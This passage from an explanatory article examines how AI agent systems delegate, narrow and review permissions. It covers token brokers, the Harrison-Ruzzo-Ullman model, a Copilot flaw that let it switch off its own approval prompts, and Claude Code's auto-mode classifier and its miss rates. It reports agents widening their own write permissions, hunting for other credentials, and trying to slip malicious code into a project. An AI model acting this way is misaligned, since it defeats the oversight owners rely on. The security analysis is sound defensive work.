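| AI user with a manager's roles | AI user | The refund agent runs with a manager's roles |

In the second row, both access lists work correctly, because the intake agent accepts clerks and the refund agent accepts anyone with a manager's roles. ServiceNow warns that an access list controls who may invoke an agent, not what the agent can do afterwards. ServiceNow also offers role masking, which narrows the roles available to an agent, but masking doesn't apply to AI users.

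### Authority and influence in a five-layer hierarchy

Surapani and colleagues number their five layers of principals from 0, the human user, to 4, the services behind the tools. The user is at layer 0 because legitimate authority starts with the user. Every later action should be traceable to something a person delegated and stay within the limits of that delegation, and that person should be able to contest the action afterwards. The numbers rank the principals by authority, but a task doesn't have to move through the layers in order. It may branch, merge or pass between agents of the same rank.

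The survey models such a system with two graphs. The delegation graph records who gave authority to whom, and the provenance graph records where information came from and where it can go. An email inbox appears in both. A sound decision about a proposed action needs both graphs, because the first shows which rights are available and the second shows whether the text behind the action should be allowed to trigger it. In the example of the manager and the complaint, the delegation graph shows no problem because the stranger appears only in the provenance graph.

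In an example from the same survey, a user authorizes an orchestrator to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one of the messages contains a payment request. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance subagent without specifying that the user's task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays, because it can authenticate the caller but can't tell that the request came from an email. If the read-only limit had been passed along with the task, the payment would have failed.

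### Rights that can only shrink

Attenuation is the rule that delegated rights may shrink at each step and never grow. One way to apply it is to give the subagent only the rights that it shares with the user. If the user may {read, comment} and the subagent may {read, pay}, the task may use

{read, comment} ∩ {read, pay} = {read}.

The subagent can't pay, because the user has no right to pay. It also can't comment, because it lacks that right itself, although the user can comment directly. If the subagent used its own account, as the shop's assistant does, the user could pay through it.

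For a user with rights U and a chain of agents with rights A₁ to Aₙ, the rights at the end of the chain are

U ∩ A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ.

An intersection contains only the rights found in every set, so adding an agent to the chain can remove rights but can't add any. Felt and colleagues' defence for Android apps uses the same rule.

The intersection can still include rights that the task doesn't require. If a manager who may {read, comment, pay} asks the same subagent to summarize some invoices, the two share {read, pay}, although a summary requires no payments. The system therefore needs a third set, T, containing the rights the task requires. Here T is {read}, so U ∩ A ∩ T is {read} again. Without T, the email in the invoice example could still cause a payment whenever the user had the right to make one.

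It's hard to work out T from an ordinary request. Surapani and colleagues point out that "triage these tickets" expresses a goal, from which the model infers operations the user never listed. Once a system has settled on T, it can attach the limits to a token. Macaroons, for example, are tokens to which any holder can add restrictions, such as an expiry time, a recipient or a maximum number of uses. An orchestrator can restrict its own macaroon before handing it to a subagent, and the subagent can't remove the restrictions. The restrictions only work if the service that receives the macaroon can interpret them.

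### Services that need more rights than their callers

Strict intersection would break many useful services, just as it would have stopped Tymshare's compiler from recording statistics. For example, a shop's clerks may have no right to edit the accounts, but every refund they issue has to appear there. A refund service with only the rights it shared with the clerk couldn't record the refund.

Java and Microsoft's .NET dealt with this through stack inspection, which Abadi and Fournet (2003) explain and criticise in *Access Control based on Execution History*. The stack is the computer's record of function calls that have started but not finished. Each piece of code has a fixed maximum set of rights, which usually depends on where the code came from. When code attempts a sensitive operation, the system allows it only if the maximum rights of all the code on the stack include that operation.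 An untrusted program therefore can't use a trusted library to delete a file it may not delete itself. If a trusted service needs more rights than its caller has, it can explicitly switch on some of its own. The refund service could check the clerk's request and then, for a single entry, switch on its right to edit the accounts.

But the stack doesn't include code that has finished. In one of Abadi and Fournet's examples, a trusted program asks an untrusted plug-in for the name of a temporary file and then deletes the file with that name. If the plug-in returns the name of an important file, stack inspection allows the deletion, because only trusted code is on the stack by then. Banerjee and Naumann describe stack inspection as useful for protecting trusted code from untrusted callers, whereas the history-based alternative also protects callers from the code they call.

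An orchestrator is in the same position as that trusted program when it acts on a subagent's answer. Claude Code's check at return covers this gap, but it only adds a warning. Abadi and Fournet would take rights away. In their design, the system keeps a set of current rights C and updates it whenever a piece of code with maximum rights S runs:

C becomes C ∩ S.

If the plug-in has no right to delete files, the program loses that right by calling it. The program doesn't regain the right when the plug-in finishes, so the deletion fails.

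Programs can regain rights in two ways. A service running for a less trusted caller can use "Grant" to add some of its own rights for one block of code, which would let the refund service record its entry. A program that has called less trusted code can check the outcome and then use "Accept" to restore rights it had before the call. Suppose an orchestrator with the rights {read, pay} asks a subagent with only {read} to look up a courier's account number. After the lookup, the orchestrator has only {read}. If ordinary code then finds the number on the shop's list of verified accounts, an "Accept" can restore the right to pay.

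These explicit steps also show auditors where to look and whom to blame when something goes wrong. Abadi and Fournet wrote code for parts of the design but hadn't built it into .NET, so they didn't measure its performance in detail.

History-based control is stricter than stack inspection, and Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann object that it may stop authorized code from running. This would probably happen to agents very often. Reading one page from an untrusted website would remove most of an agent's important rights for the rest of the session, unless some check could justify restoring them. Such a check would be hard to write for a summary, because code can't establish that a summary is honest as easily as it can compare an account number with a list.

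Another solution is to let the service keep its extra rights but narrow what callers can ask it to do. Tymshare could have had a small program record the compiler's statistics, adding one entry at a time in a fixed format, and given only that program the right to write to the file. Users and the compiler would both have the right to call the program, so the intersection rule would allow the call. The program would still be endorsed code in Rajani and colleagues' sense, so someone would have to check it, but it would be small enough for a person to read in full and work out everything a caller can make it do.

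How well this works depends on how narrow the service is. A refund function that accepts an order number and looks up the amount itself can do little besides refund that order. An AI user on ServiceNow's platform may also have a single purpose, but if the agent accepts free text and can choose among several tools, nobody can list everything a caller might get it to do.

### What a token can record about a chain

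Token exchange can preserve the clerk's identity through each handoff. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard also known as RFC 8693, defines how a program can trade the token it received for one to use at the next service. The new token can identify both the user and the agent (delegation) or only the user (impersonation). Under impersonation, the service can't distinguish the agent from the user.

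The shop would want delegation. The assistant would send the clerk's token as the "subject token" and its own as the "actor token" to the authorization server, which issues the tokens. The billing agent would make a second exchange in the same way.

| Stage | Subject | Current actor | Earlier actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk logs in | Clerk | None | None |
| The assistant exchanges the token | Clerk | Assistant | None |
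| The billing agent exchanges the token | Clerk | Billing agent | Assistant |

The payment service would then receive the clerk's identity with the $900 refund request and could hold the refund for a manager. Impersonation would allow this too, but the payment service would log the refund as if the clerk had acted alone.

The standard permits a narrower token at each exchange but doesn't require one. A service must base its decision only on the token's main contents and the current actor, because earlier actors are "informational only". The payment service therefore couldn't refuse a refund on the ground that the request had passed through an agent the shop no longer trusted. The exchange also doesn't link the old and new tokens, so cancelling the clerk's token may not cancel the billing agent's. Jones and colleagues leave that to each implementation, along with the tokens' security properties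 and which parties to trust.

Proposals to fill some of these gaps are still drafts. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six standard ways to preserve, disclose and validate the list of actors. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent those actors across several kinds of token.

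Even a complete and verified list can't prove that the clerk asked for this refund. The assistant might have misread $90 as $900, or acted on text in a customer's complaint, and the tokens would look the same.

The record is harder to maintain if the agents belong to different organisations. If the courier's own agent took part in a refund, the shop couldn't make the courier's systems preserve the clerk's identity or cancel a token promptly. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that interactions between agents can cause failures "that no single organisation's controls can reach".

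### A broker that narrows each token

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, hold that an agent should be unable to exceed the authority someone explicitly delegated to it, even if an attacker fully controls the output of every agent's model. They derive eight requirements from this standard and check four widely used products against them. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen meet none of the requirements by default. The authorization rules in the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) do better.

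| Requirement | MCP authorization rules |
|---|---|
| Trace every step's authority to a person | Partly |
| Only narrow rights at each handoff | No |
| Bind each token to one running program | Partly |
| Issue short-lived tokens | Yes |
| Replace keys automatically | Partly |
| Make cancellations take effect promptly | Partly |
| Keep a complete, tamper-evident log | No |
| Decide outside the model | Partly |

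Dantuluri and Sundi's evidence varies by product. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP specification. None of the three frameworks claims to be an authorization system, so the result describes what developers have to add.

Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker that sits between the agents and their tools. It turns the permission a person grants into a signed token. At each handoff, the broker issues a new, short-lived token that covers only the subtask and works only for the program that receives it. The broker checks every tool call against the token, without using a model, and logs the chain of delegation. If someone cancels a token, the tokens derived from it stop working too.

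In 2,000 random simulated delegations, an attacker-controlled subagent could perform an average of 1.5 actions with the broker. Without the broker, when every agent held the same broad token, the subagent could perform all 8,100 actions in the simulation. With the broker, it could perform exactly the actions in its delegated subtask, so the average of 1.5 mainly reflects how small the researchers made the subtasks. More generally, adding tools to a system that uses the broker doesn't increase what such a subagent can reach.

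The broker also resisted 11 direct attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. Guessing a valid signature is practically impossible, so the 200,000 tokens mostly tested for programming errors. In another test, a stolen token worked when the thief could also present the victim's program identity, which Dantuluri and Sundi had assumed attackers couldn't do.

Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to respond. The tests didn't include a live model, and the broker isn't yet integrated with any of the frameworks. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a related product. They haven't released the broker's code.

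Like CapScope, the broker can't prevent the misuse of rights that someone has deliberately granted. If the subtask is to pay a supplier, planted text might still change which approved supplier gets the money.

### Grants with a purpose and a destination

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, try to make the limits more specific. Their system gives each agent a grant that lists its holder, its purpose, the kinds of data it covers, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many more times the agent may delegate. If L, O and S are the sets of data labels, operations and destinations, and d is the remaining number of handoffs, an agent with grant p can create a grant c for a subagent only if

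L(c) ⊆ L(p), O(c) ⊆ O(p), S(c) ⊆ S(p) and d(c) < d(p).

The new grant's purpose must also fall within the old grant's purpose. Cancelling a grant cancels all the grants below it, which matters when a subagent is still waiting in a queue after the user has cancelled the task.

For example, an orchestrator summarising a confidential contract might hand the formatting to a subagent. The orchestrator can send text to the user and to internal systems, but it grants the subagent permission to send text only to the user. If a clause planted in the contract leads the subagent to propose sending the text to an outside address, a monitor outside the model blocks the transfer.

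The basic test paired 45 attacks with 45 legitimate actions, and the monitor decided all 90 correctly. Tran-Truong and colleagues describe this as a conformance check, because each attack openly broke one of the monitor's rules. They then had two small open models play the subagent in the 45 attacks. One model proposed the attacker's action in 42 cases and the other in 44, and the monitor blocked every attempt. Stronger models might propose such actions less often, but the monitor's decisions don't depend on the model.

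In longer conversations with one of the models, confidential data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in 9 with it. The monitor blocked no legitimate tasks. All nine leaks came from a code review task whose permitted destination was a publicly visible comment. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor of this kind can prevent such leaks, because it ignores message content and so can't distinguish a harmless comment from one that contains a secret if the requests are otherwise identical. The proof has the same form as the one about two refund requests with the same key.

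Another defence, a monitor that searched outgoing messages for the secret, prevented every leak in 26 harder attacks but also blocked four of the five legitimate disclosures. A fixed list of permitted destinations and DelegateGuard each allowed three leaks in those attacks. Grants helped in ten other cases, in which an agent tried either to act after the user had cancelled the task or to send the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination. DelegateGuard refused all ten, while the fixed list allowed them.

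Every later grant depends on the one at the top of the chain, which the prototype creates from a template for each type of task. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one convenient outside destination to this first grant and left the monitor unchanged, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. The 15 that still failed were those in which an agent acted after its grant had been cancelled.

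## Changes to the settings that decide what is reviewed

The shop could weaken its refund review by changing the rule behind it, much as one extra destination in the first grant weakened DelegateGuard. While the clerks' limit is $100, the payment system can hold a $900 refund. Raising the limit to $1,000 changes the rule but moves no money, so a check on payments never runs. After that, a clerk's $900 refund is within the limit.

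A single click can both approve a command and change which later commands need approval. When GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, asks to run a command in the editor VS Code, the user can allow it once or choose "Always Allow". According to VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*, "Always Allow" saves a rule for future sessions. If the rule matches the first words of the command, it also allows the same command with other arguments, which the user has not read.

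### What counts as a rule

An agent system keeps its rules in several places, and some of them don't look like security settings.

| Rule | What it determines | A change that would loosen review in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Approval settings | When the agent must ask a person | The assistant no longer asks before large refunds |
| Allow-lists | Which commands, accounts or addresses pass without review | Someone adds an unverified bank account |
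| Trusted servers | Which outside servers can supply tools | The assistant accepts tools from a server nobody has examined |
| Registered tools | What the agent can call | The assistant gets a tool that credits customers' balances, which the refund rule doesn't cover |
| Role assignments | What each account may do | A clerk's account gets a manager's role |
| Instruction files | What guidance the model reads | Someone deletes the line about asking a manager |

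Instruction files differ from the other settings because, as VS Code's security guide warns, instructions "guide the model; they aren't an enforcement boundary". Deleting the line about managers wouldn't change which refunds the payment system accepts, though the assistant might propose more large ones. If the reviewer is a model, however, its instructions are the rules it applies. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users can edit the parts of the tool's classifier instructions that list trusted services, blocked kinds of action and exceptions.

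Role assignments can also change as a side effect of ordinary work. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier blocked this because the role granted far more access than the person had asked for.

### The access matrix

If changing a rule can have the same effect as a privileged action, the rule needs protection too. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes rights and changes to rights in a single model. Its access matrix has a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. Subjects also count as objects, so one subject can have rights over another.

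The matrix changes only through a fixed set of commands. A command can require certain rights to be present in certain cells. It then enters or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, this command lets a file's owner share it:

if own is in (owner, file), enter read into (friend, file).

The safety question is whether a right can ever reach a principal who should not have it. Formally, a starting matrix is unsafe for a right r if some sequence of commands would enter r into a cell that didn't contain it. Almost any useful system is unsafe in this sense, because owners are supposed to be able to share their files. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing the trusted subjects from the matrix before asking whether the others could spread the right by themselves.

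### Two changes that look harmless

Suppose the shop has a group of accounts called Reports, whose members may read the sales figures. Whoever joins a group gets its rights, so the system has this command for the right to approve refunds:

if add members is in (x, group) and approve is in (group, refunds), enter approve into (y, refunds).

Here x is the account that adds a member, and y is the new member. On Monday, an administrator lets the assistant add members to Reports, so that new staff can see the sales figures without waiting. On Tuesday, another administrator gives Reports the right to approve large refunds, because all its members are accountants. The matrix now contains:

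| | Reports group | Sales figures | Large refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Add members (since Monday) | | |
| Reports group | | Read | Approve (since Tuesday) |
| Clerk | | | |

Monday's change lets the assistant add members to a group, which looks harmless because the group can only read sales figures. Tuesday's change lets the group approve large refunds, which looks harmless because every member is an accountant. Together, the changes let the assistant add a clerk, who can then approve large refunds.

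If the administrators count as trusted, the clerk had no way to gain the right to approve refunds on Monday evening but had one by Tuesday evening. A reviewer who looked only at the changed cell each time would probably accept both changes. Asking the safety question about the whole matrix after each change would reveal the problem on Tuesday, whichever administrator had acted first.

The analysis covers only the routes written into its commands. Harrison and colleagues show how to represent a subject that reads a file through another subject. Their command enters the right to read in the matrix and immediately deletes it. The matrix ends up unchanged, but they still count this as a leak. The shop would need a similar command for refunds that the assistant issues on a clerk's behalf. Without it, the analysis would wrongly show that clerks can't obtain large refunds.

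### Why no general test exists

Harrison and colleagues proved that the safety question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly for every protection system and starting matrix. Their proof uses the Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will reach its final state.

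The proof builds a protection system that imitates a given machine:

1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and the right "own" connects each subject to the next.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has to itself.
3. The machine's current state becomes another such right, which belongs to the subject at the machine's position on the tape.
4. Each move of the machine becomes a command that deletes the old symbol and state and enters the new ones. If the machine moves past the end of the tape used so far, the command creates a new subject.

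The right that stands for the final state appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that always answered the safety question could therefore also determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

The proof needs commands that perform several operations at once and can keep creating subjects. The question remains undecidable even in the monotonic case, where commands never remove anything, according to Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. The original paper also had a gap concerning rights to one particular object, such as the shop's large refunds. Tripunitara and Li filled it in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* and showed that this version of the question is undecidable too.

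More restricted systems are easier to analyse. If each command performs only one operation, an algorithm can decide whether the system is safe by checking command sequences up to a certain length. Tripunitara and Li found an error in part of the 1976 argument about this case and supplied a corrected proof. Single-operation commands are unrealistic, though, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. Safety is also decidable if no command can create anything, but the analysis can take impractically long. O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from a security textbook, describes a more useful exception, a specific system presented by Jones, Lipton and Snyder in 1976, whose safety can be decided in time proportional to its size.

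The shop can still analyse its own small matrix by hand in a few minutes. The result matters more for a platform where agents can create further agents and give them rights, because creating agents provides the unlimited tape. A limit on the number of agents makes the question decidable in principle, but Harrison and colleagues warn that such limits don't make it easy. The platform's designers would do better to keep the commands for changing rights few and simple.

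### A coding assistant that could edit its own approval setting

In August 2025, Microsoft fixed CVE-2025-53773, a flaw that involved a coding assistant's access to its own settings. The CVE Program's official record, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), classes it as command injection that lets an unauthorized attacker run code on the user's machine. The record rates its severity at 7.8 out of 10 and lists Visual Studio 2022 as affected from version 17.14.0 until the fix in 17.14.12. Microsoft's advisory of the same title (2025) adds that an attack required some action by the user and that nobody was known to have exploited it.

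Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773* attributes the flaw to Copilot's ability to change project files, including a settings file, without the user's approval. Willison (2025) explains in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* that changes to that file could turn off Copilot's approval prompts, and that the same issue arises when agents that share a machine can change each other's settings.

Copilot was allowed to edit files in the project, including the settings file. The rule for file edits left the target out of its key, so it didn't take into account which file was being edited and treated a change to the approval setting like a correction to a comment.

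Microsoft's advisory names the fixed version but doesn't describe the change. The release notes for VS Code, a separate Microsoft editor that also runs Copilot, give more detail. *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), published that September, describes a new confirmation prompt for agents' edits to sensitive files, such as configuration files. By default, the prompt covers common system folders, files whose names begin with a dot, and anything outside the project. Users can change which files it covers, so the list of protected files also needs protection.

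According to the current security guide, the prompt applies to supported edits, but commands and other tools may still change a sensitive file, and modes that approve everything automatically can skip the prompt.

### Users who loosen their own review

Users also weaken review deliberately, mostly to avoid interruptions. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing shell commands to run without approval. It reported that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules for interpreters, such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so allowing every use of one is nearly as broad as allowing every command.

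Anthropic doesn't specify whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. Otherwise, about half of them did, or roughly a quarter of all active users. Either way, broad rules were common, and Anthropic reported that use was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts bypassed altogether.

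In auto mode, these rules would also keep actions from reaching the classifier, because Claude Code applies a user's allow-rules first. A rule that allows everything in Python, for example, would exempt every Python program. Auto mode therefore sets aside rules that it recognises as allowing arbitrary code and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of broad rules can't be complete. Claude Code leaves the settings file unchanged, and the broad rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

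VS Code's developers took a firmer approach to a setting that approved every tool in every project. They had found that people turned it on "without thinking deeply enough about the consequences", and that some wrongly believed they needed it to approve terminal commands automatically. The September 2025 release renamed the setting without carrying over the old value, so everyone who wanted it had to turn it on again, and added a warning on first use. This inconvenienced people who had chosen the setting knowingly, but only once.

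### Telling the agent not to change its limits

An agent can loosen its own limits while trying to be helpful. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) describes a case in which a user wanted a new file, but the agent wasn't allowed to save anything in the user's home folder. The agent added that folder to its own list of permitted locations, though the user had never asked for wider access, and then created the file.

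The agent ran on Dispach, a runtime that gives every agent a tool for editing its own configuration. Hossain and Mahmud divided the settings by purpose. An agent may change settings that give it something to do, such as its schedule, but not settings that control where it can write, who can contact it, or how the runtime enforces its limits. Hossain and Mahmud compared two ways of protecting six settings of the second kind. One was to tell the model in its instructions not to change them, and the other was to have the configuration tool refuse the changes.

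Half of the test requests for protected changes named the change. The other half described only a goal that the agent could most easily reach by making a protected change. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Luna saved a forbidden change.

| Protection | Requests that described a goal | Requests that named the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Instructions naming the protected settings | 10 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
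| Instructions describing the forbidden effects | 0 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
| Both sets of instructions | 3 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Refusal by the configuration tool | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Each set of instructions worked only when the request used similar language. A shop's assistant that was told "never edit the refund limit" might therefore still edit it when a clerk asked it to stop large refunds from getting stuck. Each column repeats the same six requests, so the samples are less informative than they look, but the pattern for each set of instructions appeared in both of its runs.

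Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna and a small open model tried to change a protected setting in 65 of the 167 cases in which the tool would refuse. None of the attempts succeeded, because the code rejects every such change. The attempts show that the check was needed. If the agents had never tried, the lack of successful changes would not have shown whether the check worked. GPT-5.6 Luna made legitimate changes about as often with the check (42 of 67 cases) as without it (21 of 36).

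The guarantee covers only changes made through the configuration tool. Hossain and Mahmud warn that an agent with a shell, which runs arbitrary commands, could change the file directly, so anyone who relies on the check must withhold the shell. This seriously restricts coding agents, which need to run commands to build and test software.

### Moving the policy out of reach

A more general solution is to keep the policy where the agent has no write permission, whichever tool it uses. For ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic requires the policy to stay outside the model's "context window, write path, and influence" and remain fixed for the whole conversation. Keeping it out of the context window wouldn't help if the agent could still edit the policy file.

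*Externalization in LLM Agents* describes a common arrangement in which the user, the project and the organisation each have separate settings, and projects can't override the organisation's rules. GitHub (2026) lets companies deliver Copilot's settings through the software that manages their employees' computers, or in a separate file on computers without such software. The policy in that file is protected only if the agent runs under an account that can't edit the file.

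One product's policy may also have no effect in another. VS Code can run Claude and Codex agents as well as Copilot, but those agents can't enforce the controls that a company sets for Copilot. VS Code therefore disables them when the controls apply, unless an administrator makes an exception. This closes the gap, but some developers lose the agent they prefer.

Hossain and Mahmud's tool refuses protected changes even when the agent's owner asks for them in conversation, because it can't tell the owner's request from one in a stranger's message that reached the agent. An owner who wants a wider limit has to edit the file personally. The tool also refuses most changes that would tighten a limit, because it can't always distinguish a narrower setting from a wider one.

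### Asking again when an approved item changes

An approval can become outdated without anyone changing the list of approvals. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) concerns Cursor, another code editor. Once a user had approved the configuration of a Model Context Protocol server, someone else with access to the file could change the configuration, and Cursor wouldn't ask the user to approve the new version. The security firm Tenable explains that Cursor tied the approval to the server's name and didn't check the contents of the configuration. Cursor fixed this in version 1.3.

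An editor can avoid the problem by storing a fingerprint of the approved configuration and asking for approval again when the configuration no longer matches it. That works for a file on the user's computer, but a server run by another company can change its behaviour while the local file stays the same. The fingerprint would also need to cover the server's list of tools and their descriptions, and even then the code behind the tools could change undetected.

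If even a spelling correction in a tool's description requires renewed approval, people will learn to accept the prompts without reading them. The editor could show what changed, so that users could approve a spelling correction quickly and take longer over a new destination for data.

### Judging a change by what it permits

Some settings can change without much review, while others need a manager or a security specialist. A sensible way to decide is to look at the most serious action that the change would exempt from review. Let U(s) be the set of actions that can take place without review under settings s. A change from s to t newly exempts

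U(t) \ U(s),

the actions that are in U(t) but not in U(s). The change should then get at least as strict a review as the most serious of those actions.

Raising the clerks' limit from $100 to $1,000 exempts a $1,000 refund from review, so the change needs a manager's approval, just as that refund would have. Allowing every use of Python exempts any Python program, including one that deletes the shop's records. In the Reports example, Monday's change exempts only reading the sales figures. Tuesday's change exempts the approval of large refunds by anyone the assistant adds to the group, provided the reviewer works out U from the whole matrix.

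U is easy to calculate for changes to limits and lists of accounts. It is much harder to calculate for a new tool that accepts free text, and for some systems the 1976 result rules out a general method. A cautious reviewer would then have to assume the worst case, so many harmless changes would go to the most senior person available.

The inconvenience depends largely on how often the rules need to change. The shop might adjust its refund limit once a year, so it is little trouble to have a manager do it in a separate program that the assistant can't use. A developer may need permission for a new command several times a day. If they had to ask an administrator each time, many developers would ask for a single rule that allowed everything.

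## Approval of single actions by people and by classifiers

When no rule settles a request in advance, a person or a classifier has to decide on each action. In March 2026, when Anthropic introduced auto mode, Claude Code's users were accepting 93% of permission prompts. By August, the company put the figure at 97%. Anthropic attributes the high rate to approval fatigue, the reflexive clicking that NIST warns about, and argues that a classifier can do better.

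### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- Overeagerness: the agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve.
- Honest mistake: the agent misjudges the effect, for example because it thinks a shared resource is a test copy.
- Prompt injection: planted text redirects the agent to an attacker's task.
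- Misalignment: the agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March that it didn't currently see this in practice, though it tests every model for it.

In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although that job could have belonged to someone else. In another, an agent whose login failed partway through a task looked for other credentials instead of asking for permission. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), said that in reported cases where GPT-5.6 deleted users' files, it had usually made "an honest mistake" while running without a sandbox or automatic review.

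Anthropic blocks the action whichever of the four causes is behind it. A deletion that destroys a colleague's work does the same harm whether the agent was careless or hostile. The check therefore doesn't have to establish a motive, which may be impossible in the moment and is often difficult even afterwards.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, faced the difficulty of judging what agents believed when they acted. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. A human maintainer refused the code, which didn't require knowing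 what the agent believed. AISI found no resulting harm. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, so the runs don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. AISI thinks the agents were trying to complete their task, but it can't yet determine how far they believed they were in a fictional test.

Still, Anthropic's argument applies only once the reviewer has recognised the danger, and the cause of the danger can affect how likely the reviewer is to recognise it. Anthropic tuned its classifier on overeagerness and honest mistakes because it had examples of those. An agent that hides its purpose may propose actions that look harmless, and OpenAI warns that its own reviewer isn't a defence against such an agent.

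The cause also matters after the block, because an agent that made an honest mistake will probably accept a correction, while one following planted text may keep trying. The user's intention matters in deciding whether to block the action at all, since the same deletion is fine if the user asked for it.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code sorts each proposed action into one of three tiers:

1. It immediately runs tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and actions that the user's own rules allow.
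2. It allows edits to files in the project folder, because users can inspect those through version control, which keeps earlier versions.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and the launch of subagents.

The classifier is instructed to judge what an action would do, however the command is worded. If the agent writes a program and then runs it, for example, the classifier should assess the program. It compares the action with more than twenty rules about what to block, looks for exceptions, and then considers whether the user authorized the action. The rules cover irreversible destruction, leaks of private data, weaker security settings and changes to shared systems. By August, Anthropic had also added "hard denies", which block actions such as sending secrets to an outside service even if the user asks for them. A user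 who wants to send secrets anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, and Anthropic instructs it to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the same model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning step by step. Most actions pass the first stage, so Claude Code rarely spends time and money on the second. Because an action stays blocked only if both stages flag it, the second stage can correct a wrong block but can't catch anything the first stage missed.

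After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the decision. Control returns to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If no user is present, Claude Code ends the process instead.

### Hiding the agent's explanations

As in the handoff checks, the classifier doesn't receive the agent's prose or its tool results. A language model may judge worse when it has more to read, especially if the agent under review wrote some of it. This is consistent with the earlier example of a hundred requests, in which giving a rule more facts never increased the minimum number of errors, because that minimum is for the best possible rule.

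Anthropic tested the classifier with different inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier do worse on overeager actions. Given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had plainly requested, so Anthropic chose to include the user's messages.

Without the tool results, the classifier can't always check the basis for an action. Suppose the agent in the "cancel my job" case had searched the cluster and found that the user owned exactly one job. The classifier would receive the job's number in the proposed deletion, but it would have no evidence of whether the agent had found the number or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation to keep planted text away from the classifier. A separate program scans tool results for such text and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

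The classifier also can't use an agent's explanation as evidence against the agent. If an agent wrote that it meant to mislead the user and then proposed a harmless-looking command, only a monitor that read the agent's reasoning could notice the intent. Anthropic regards the two kinds of monitoring as complementary.

### What the classifier missed in March

Anthropic tested the classifier itself and published the results in March.

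| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees: harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions: dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data: dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the wrong blocks but increases the number of dangerous actions that get through. At a wrong-block rate of 0.4%, a long task with 500 tool calls would have two wrong blocks on average. That is tolerable if each one leads only to a retry, as Anthropic says it usually does.

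The 17% corresponds to about nine of the 52 overeager actions. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%, even if the sample were random. The sample was not random, because Anthropic collected the actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The test therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for the classifier to detect.

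A miss rate of 17% also shows why auto mode limits repeated denials. If an agent made three dangerous attempts, and the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each, at least one would get through with probability

1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%.

This is only a rough illustration because real attempts resemble one another, but each further attempt is another chance for the classifier to make a mistake.

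### Reading consent too broadly

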